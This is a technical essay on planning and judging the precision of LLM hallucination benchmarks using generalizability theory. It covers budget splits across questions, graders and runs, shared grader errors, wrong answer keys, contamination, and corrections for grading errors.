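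| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error of the difference, in F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Here a "search" is a whole sequence of queries, and the repeated answers use the same retrieved documents. Adding questions was the best use of tokens. But Ning and colleagues could not tell whether the design with 446 questions was better value for money than the one with 174 questions, which needs fewer than half as many search requests.

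However, more questions can't replace graders. In Messing's safety data, moving from one grader and one grading prompt to three of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with three graders, five prompts and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. Grading fewer responses with more graders reduced the error by 9% at the original cost.

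An older example from education shows the opposite. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* compares two designs for a test in which raters score students' work on several tasks. Five tasks with three raters gave an Eρ² of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82 with a third fewer ratings. The student × task component was 0.493 and the student × rater component was zero, so extra raters could do little to reduce error. In their D-studies of student essays, Song and colleagues also found that adding tasks raised the coefficient for both human and AI raters. With the same number of tasks and raters, human raters had higher coefficients than AI raters.

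The best design thus depends on the variance components, and a fixed number borrowed from another study can be badly wrong. The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended set numbers of runs for audits of brand recommendations, but the corrected version withdraws them because they came from synthetic data. On real data, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 across five versions of a single question. The paper now recommends calculating the number from a pilot. For a coefficient of 0.8, the number of runs needed is four times the ratio of the residual variance to the variance between the things being compared, because averaging over that many runs reduces the error variance to a quarter of the variance between them.

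### How good are the forecasts?

Unusually, Ning and colleagues checked their D-study's predictions. They used variance components from a separate pilot of 96 questions to predict the standard errors of the three designs, and all three predictions were within 4% of the actual values. A simpler rule, which divides the pilot's standard error by the square root of the factor by which the number of questions increased, was just as accurate.

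Forecasts about the number of searches were less reliable. On the same 48 questions, searches accounted for 16.5% of the variance when the analysis included two searches per question and 55% when it included five. A pilot with two conditions of a facet can show that the facet matters, but not how much a third or fourth would help.

Messing tested whether a D-study leads to better use of a budget, using simulations based on real MMLU answers. The simulations compared three strategies: asking each question three times, asking as many questions as possible once each, and following the D-study. Repeating questions gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of following the D-study. Asking each question once stopped reducing the error when all 200 questions had been used, while the D-study strategy went on to add wordings and reached half that error at larger budgets. With more questions available, asking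 each one once would have kept reducing the error for longer.

### Spending a fixed budget

1. **Write down the claim.** It should say whether the result is a ranking or a rate, which facets are fixed, and how small a difference or margin the decision requires. A buyer choosing between two models that are likely to differ by 5 points has no use for a test that can detect only 15.

2. **Run a pilot.** It needs several conditions of every random facet, because a facet with a single condition drops out of the analysis. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per question in the pilot, mainly to measure the noise.

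3. **Calculate each term of the error and reduce the largest one first,** taking its cost into account. Components from a small pilot are imprecise, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with the ends of their intervals and prefer a design that does well throughout.

4. **Spread conditions over the questions where possible.** Four wordings can each cover a quarter of the questions for the price of one. NCME's writing test shows a similar gain. With the same two raters for all three essay prompts, Eρ² is 0.74. With a different pair for each prompt it is 0.76, because six raters share the same number of ratings.

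5. **Give every model the same questions, wordings and graders.** *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also recommends using the same items for all models.

6. **Check the precision again with the final data,** and publish that figure in place of the forecast.

For step 3, suppose the claim in the invented example is a ranking on short answers, four wordings share the questions, and the budget is 1,000 grades per model. The calculation treats the whole remainder as variation between answers, so adding graders doesn't reduce it.

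| Questions | Graders | Relative error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.3 | 10.5 points |
| 500 | 2 | 9.6 | 8.6 points |
| 333 | 3 | 8.9 | 8.3 points |
| 250 | 4 | 9.1 | 8.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 15.1 | 10.8 points |

At the best split, questions and graders contribute about equally to the error (3.9 and 4.0). The design with three graders also needs a third as many answers from each model. Anand's calculations for real question sets show the same pattern. On MT-Bench, the best use of 120 grades per system was 30 questions with four graders, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 questions with ten. Using a single run was best at every budget.

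Detecting a 5-point difference in this example would take about 1,100 questions, eight wordings and eight graders, or 8,800 grades per model. If the claim is limited to one named grader, 1,000 questions and four wordings are enough to detect a difference of 4.2 points with 1,000 grades. Most evaluators will find the second claim much easier to support, and it is honest as long as they name the grader next to the result.

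These calculations treat questions as free, but a checked factual question can cost far more than a model's answer to it. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs in that case:

$$
R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}
$$

Both variances are for a single model. The ratio of the variances in their data is 0.28, so if a question costs as much as 20 answers, running each question two or three times is about optimal. The exact number of runs isn't critical, because precision changes little around the optimum.

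Human labels need a budget too if the evaluator uses them to correct a grader's scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule for this. If *m* is the number of human labels and *n* the number of grader scores for one model, the best ratio is

$$
\frac{m}{n}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a score}}{\text{cost of a label}}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{correction}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}}
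$$

Here σ²_correction measures the uncertainty in the correction, and σ²_sampling measures the variation between scores. If the two are equal and a label costs 50 times as much as a score, the best share of answers to label is about one in seven. In the paper's experiment, the best share was about 17%, but only 5% of the answers had labels. Labels are better value when several models share them, but sharing works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on all the models.

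### What to report with the result

Anand checked 227 papers that used language models as graders to compare systems. About 70% stated the number of questions, 46% reported any kind of uncertainty, and 20% said whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. A reader can't reconstruct a D-study from so little. Besides the details of the G-study, a published hallucination rate or ranking should come with:

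- the claim, including which graders and wordings would have been acceptable;
- the denominator of the rate;
- the number of formats, questions, wordings, graders and runs, and which of them the evaluator crossed;
- the exact versions of the models and graders, the dates of the calls and the text of every prompt;
- for a ranking, Eρ² and the smallest detectable difference;
- for a rate, the 95% margin from the absolute error, next to the margin from question sampling alone;
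- the number of set-ups the evaluator tried, including those left out of the result.

The last item matters because choosing among set-ups biases the result. In the invented example, a model's short-answer rate has a standard deviation of 5.7 points across combinations of wording and grader. A developer who tried five set-ups, each with its own wording and grader, and published the lowest rate would understate the model's rate by nearly 7 points on average.

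## When is a dependable hallucination rate still wrong?

A hallucination rate can be wrong even if it would hardly change with other questions, wordings or graders, because an error that is the same under every condition doesn't make scores vary. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The readings have high reliability, because they agree with one another, but low validity, because they don't match the actual temperature.

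### How a shared error becomes signal

Suppose three models have true hallucination rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and several graders mark every answer. In each of the last two columns, all the graders make the same mistake.

| | True rate | Every grader adds 10 points to every model | Every grader adds 15 points to model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 35% |
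| Model C | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Variance between models | 100 | 100 | 175 |

The graders agree perfectly, so if other error is negligible, Eρ² is 1 in both cases. The 10 points added to every model only raise the overall average. The 15 points added to B count as a real difference between models and put B and C in the wrong order.

In symbols, let *b* be the shared error that affects all models equally and $b_m$ the shared error specific to one model. A grader's rate for a model is then

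$$X_{mg}=(\mu+b)+(\nu_m+b_m)+\nu_g+\nu_{mg}$$

The data contain only the sums in parentheses, so no analysis of the scores can separate the error from the truth. Suppose the true variance between models is 40 and the relative error is 10, which gives an Eρ² of 0.80. Adding a shared error with a variance of 20, uncorrelated with the true rates, raises Eρ² to 0.86 but lowers the correlation between reported and true rates from 0.89 to 0.76.

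### The length test

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* builds an error of this kind into its simulated data. Three language models and three people score 120 written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5. The language models give extra credit for length, and the people don't. The usual checks all look good:

- Repeated runs agree closely, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.91 to 0.94.
- Averaging four prompts and three graders gives an Eρ² of 0.93.
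- The average correlates at 0.88 with the human average, and the two have almost the same mean.

The error appears only when the tutorial subtracts the human score from the automated score for each request and compares the difference with length. The difference grows by 0.23 points (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32) for each standard deviation of length (9.5 words). The universe-score variance is also higher for the language models than for the people (1.089 against 0.871), because the models' variance includes the effect of length.

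The test uses the difference from human scores because longer requests may really be better. A hallucination study needs the same precaution, because longer answers tend to have higher hallucination rates. The evaluator can have people mark a random sample of answers, then check whether the gap between human and grader marks changes with length. The gap will also grow with length if graders use a wider range of scores than people do, but in the simulated data this could explain only about 0.05 of the 0.23 points.

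Real data confirm that consistency can be uninformative about accuracy. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 models with various prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters of 189 interviews. Their ratings of different symptoms were highly consistent, with a median Cronbach's α of 0.91. But across raters, this consistency correlated at only 0.02 with how well they identified patients whose own questionnaires indicated depression. Agreement across rewordings correlated more strongly with it (0.71), though choosing raters by that agreement did no better than a sensible default.

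### Wrong answer keys

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 questions. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates and other unsuitable questions, then checked the answer keys of the remaining 1,218 against several sources. They dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They then replaced single-value answers to numerical questions with acceptable ranges. That step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 56.5% to 58.4%, with no change to the model or the questions.

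In a G-study, a question with a wrong answer key looks like a hard question. If 5% of the keys are wrong and models never decline to answer, a true hallucination rate of 10% is measured as 14.5%, and a true rate of 2% as 6.9%. The most reliable models' rates are therefore overstated by the largest proportion.

Selecting difficult questions raises the proportion with wrong keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and an evaluator keeps only the questions that some trial models fail. If the models fail 20% of the sound questions and all 30 with wrong keys, 13% of the questions in the final test have wrong keys. Before checking the keys, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had failed, so their 12% may overstate the problem in the original SimpleQA. Evaluators should check keys after filtering for difficulty, as Cheng and colleagues did for the FACTS memory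 task.

The benchmarks used to test graders have the same problem. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to find suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks, and people then reviewed those labels. This saves work, but it misses any wrong label that all four models accept. For long research reports, *DeepFact* (2026) argues that even expert labels are a fragile standard, because experts overlook evidence and few people are qualified to check their work.

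### Graders that make the same mistakes

A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted any title missing from the relevant catalogue as a hallucination. A common text-matching rule gives the same verdict every time, so it adds no noise, but it accepts any long title that contains all the words of a shorter catalogue entry. On a sample of toys, the rule judged 6% of the titles to be missing from the catalogue, while a human annotator judged 51% to be missing.

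Using a panel of language models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking whether a document supports a claim. If the errors of *k* graders have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

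independent graders. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar graders would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

When all graders make the same mistake about an answer, they agree, so a D-study treats the mistake as a property of the answer. Choosing graders from different companies doesn't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained the shared errors.

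### Questions in the training data

A model whose training data included a benchmark's questions and answers can repeat the answers without being reliable on other facts. If this contamination helps all models equally, every measured hallucination rate is too low. If it helps some models more than others, the analysis counts their advantage as signal, which is why Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be measuring contamination.

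*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models have seen the factuality benchmark TruthfulQA. The evidence for MMLU is more detailed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 513 MMLU questions and found signs of memorization on an average of 72.5% of them. Asking questions in a more indirect way lowered accuracy by 20 points in law and ethics, though some of that drop may come from harder wording.

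Models with search tools can also find a benchmark during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages with the source text behind a question, and pages with the answer. Finding the source text is less clearly a problem in a test of factual reliability, because users want a search tool to find good sources. It is a bigger problem when the question is supposed to require several steps of research.

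Stanford AIMS Lab describes a check for unusual patterns of answers. Suppose a statistical model gives a weak language model a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, and the language model gets it right. The squared standardized residual is then 0.95²/(0.05 × 0.95) = 19, compared with an expected average of 1. Several surprising successes on one question suggest memorization, and surprising failures by strong models can reveal an error in the answer key. The check fails if all the models memorized the question, because the question then looks easy. Newly written private questions of similar difficulty can show whether the measured hallucination rates are too low.

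### Missing kinds of question

No variance component accounts for the kinds of questions a benchmark leaves out. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so produces "precise and incomplete estimates".

SimpleQA's mix of questions is uneven. About 33% of its answers are dates and 24% are people's names, and 119 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Suppose a model gives false answers to 60% of date questions and 40% of others. Its hallucination rate is 47% if a third of the questions are about dates and 42% if a tenth are. Adding questions in the same proportions would make the 47% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 42%.

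The effect seems small for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.1% on the full set and 54.0% after Haas and colleagues removed duplicates and balanced the kinds of answer. But they also favoured hard questions, which could have hidden an improvement. Their cleaning created a new gap by removing 809 questions whose sources restrict crawling by AI companies. Comparing the set with a log of users' real questions is a better way to find missing kinds of question than any analysis of scores.

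### Changes behind the same name

A study that collects all its data in one week includes only one condition of the facet "date". If a company then updates the model without renaming it, the published rate describes a model that users can no longer access. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, describe a served model's name as "a service declaration", not proof of which weights are running.

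The software used to run a model can also affect its results. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with a different program, a median of 21% of its screening decisions changed. Dutta and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions also differed between two periods, though corrections to their procedure may explain the difference.

Graders also change. The safety benchmark AILuminate began with a panel of graders and switched to a single specially trained grader in version 1.2. Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, so its scores and the original SimpleQA scores come from different grading as well as different questions.

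An evaluator can detect such changes by regrading a stored set of human-labeled answers every month. If the marks shift by more than the usual noise, the grader has changed. If the marks hold steady but a model's hallucination rate on the same questions shifts, the model has probably changed.

### Correcting a rate for grading errors

Suppose a grader catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a share *p* of all answers is false, the observed rate is

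$$0.80\,p+0.05\,(1-p)=0.05+0.75\,p$$

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

At low rates, most flags are false alarms. A model that hallucinates five times as often as another (10% against 2%) appears to do so less than twice as often. Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}-0.05}{0.75}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. Its denominator is the share of false answers caught minus the share of true answers wrongly flagged. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this difference can be small even when a grader's overall accuracy is high.

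Human labels are needed to estimate both shares, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. With *n* graded answers, an observed rate *r*, a share *s* caught among $n_1$ labelled false answers and a share *f* flagged among $n_0$ labelled true ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{p^2s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

With 1,000 graded answers, 50 labelled false answers and 150 labelled true ones, the standard error is 2.7 points for a corrected hallucination rate of 10% and 2.6 points for a corrected rate of 2%. The 95% interval for the 2% rate therefore includes zero. In both cases most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more true answers would reduce the uncertainty most.

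Ravikumar applied the correction to the catalogue study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the grader, using 201 human labels. For toys, the four models' rates went from 49–61% to 44–65%. The published figures imply that the grader caught about 80% of the titles missing from the toy catalogue and wrongly flagged about 24% of those in it. These errors nearly cancel at a true rate of about 55%, so the correction mainly widens the gaps between the models' rates. For films, where the raw rates were 0.6–2.7%, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Only three labelled film titles were outside the catalogue, so Ravikumar sensibly kept the raw rates as the main result.

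### Why borrowed labels can make things worse

The labels must come from the same task, because a grader's error rates depend on what it is grading. Ravikumar's grader disagreed with the annotator on 2% of the films, 8% of the businesses and 22% of the toys. Lin measured how much each rater overstated depression in one set of interviews, then subtracted that amount from the ratings in another. The median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, but 34% were actually above the questionnaire's threshold.

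Error rates can also differ between models on the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
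| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −64 to 53 |
| Human average, adjusted with the grader's marks | 14.9 | 6 to 24 |

The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so sharing error rates made an already wrong result worse. PPI++, the method in the last row, starts with the average of the human labels and gives the grader's marks less weight when they are less informative. It got the direction right but overstated the lead. Replacing a grader this weak would be better than correcting its marks.

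The labels must also use the same unit as the rate. If a grader has an independent 80% chance of catching each false claim, it will catch at least one of three in the same answer 99% of the time, so the 80% can't be used to correct a rate per answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about its own correction, and adds that a reported rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate without human data. The labelled answers should be a random sample. If people label mostly flagged answers, both the share caught and the false-alarm rate will look too high unless the analyst reweights the sample.

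Even a good correction gives only the rate the annotators would have reported. If they share a false belief with the models, the corrected rate is still too low.

### Are the models a sample of anything?

Eρ² treats the tested models as a random sample, but nobody draws models at random. The 15 models in the FACTS data come from four companies, which build new versions from old ones and train on overlapping data. The variance component for models arguably doesn't estimate the variance of any definite population. Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If 12 models form four families of three, and scores within a family correlate at 0.6, the average of the 12 is only as precise as an average of five or six unrelated models.

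An evaluator can respond by treating the models as fixed, as Messing does and as Usami and colleagues do with their graders. The variance between models then describes only how far apart the named models are. Their rates, standard errors and smallest detectable differences remain valid because these depend on the sampling of questions, wordings and graders. However, the evaluator can no longer draw conclusions about other models or predict how well the test will rank next year's releases.

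Another option is to keep the models random and report wide intervals for Eρ², even if they cover most of the range from 0 to 1, as in Gringras' study of five models. This preserves the broader claim, but the intervals are often too wide to be useful. They also usually assume that the models are independent, so for related models even a wide interval may be too narrow. Resampling whole companies would keep related models together, but four companies are too few for that to work well.

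Item response models, which give each model an ability and each question a difficulty, offer a third approach. If the analyst estimates each ability separately, the models need not come from any population, and each gets its own standard error. But this approach assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's answers, which is doubtful given the low correlations between the FACTS tasks. It also usually assumes that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, which is false if models share errors on particular questions. With only 12 models, the estimated difficulty of a question has a standard error of about 0.6 in log-odds, even when the question is well matched to the models' abilities. Analysts often stabilize the estimates by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution, but this again treats the models as a sample from a population.

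Treating models as fixed is the best compromise for a published ranking, since most readers want to choose among the models it names. A researcher who wants to predict results for future models has to treat the current ones as a sample, and should say which future models that sample is meant to represent.
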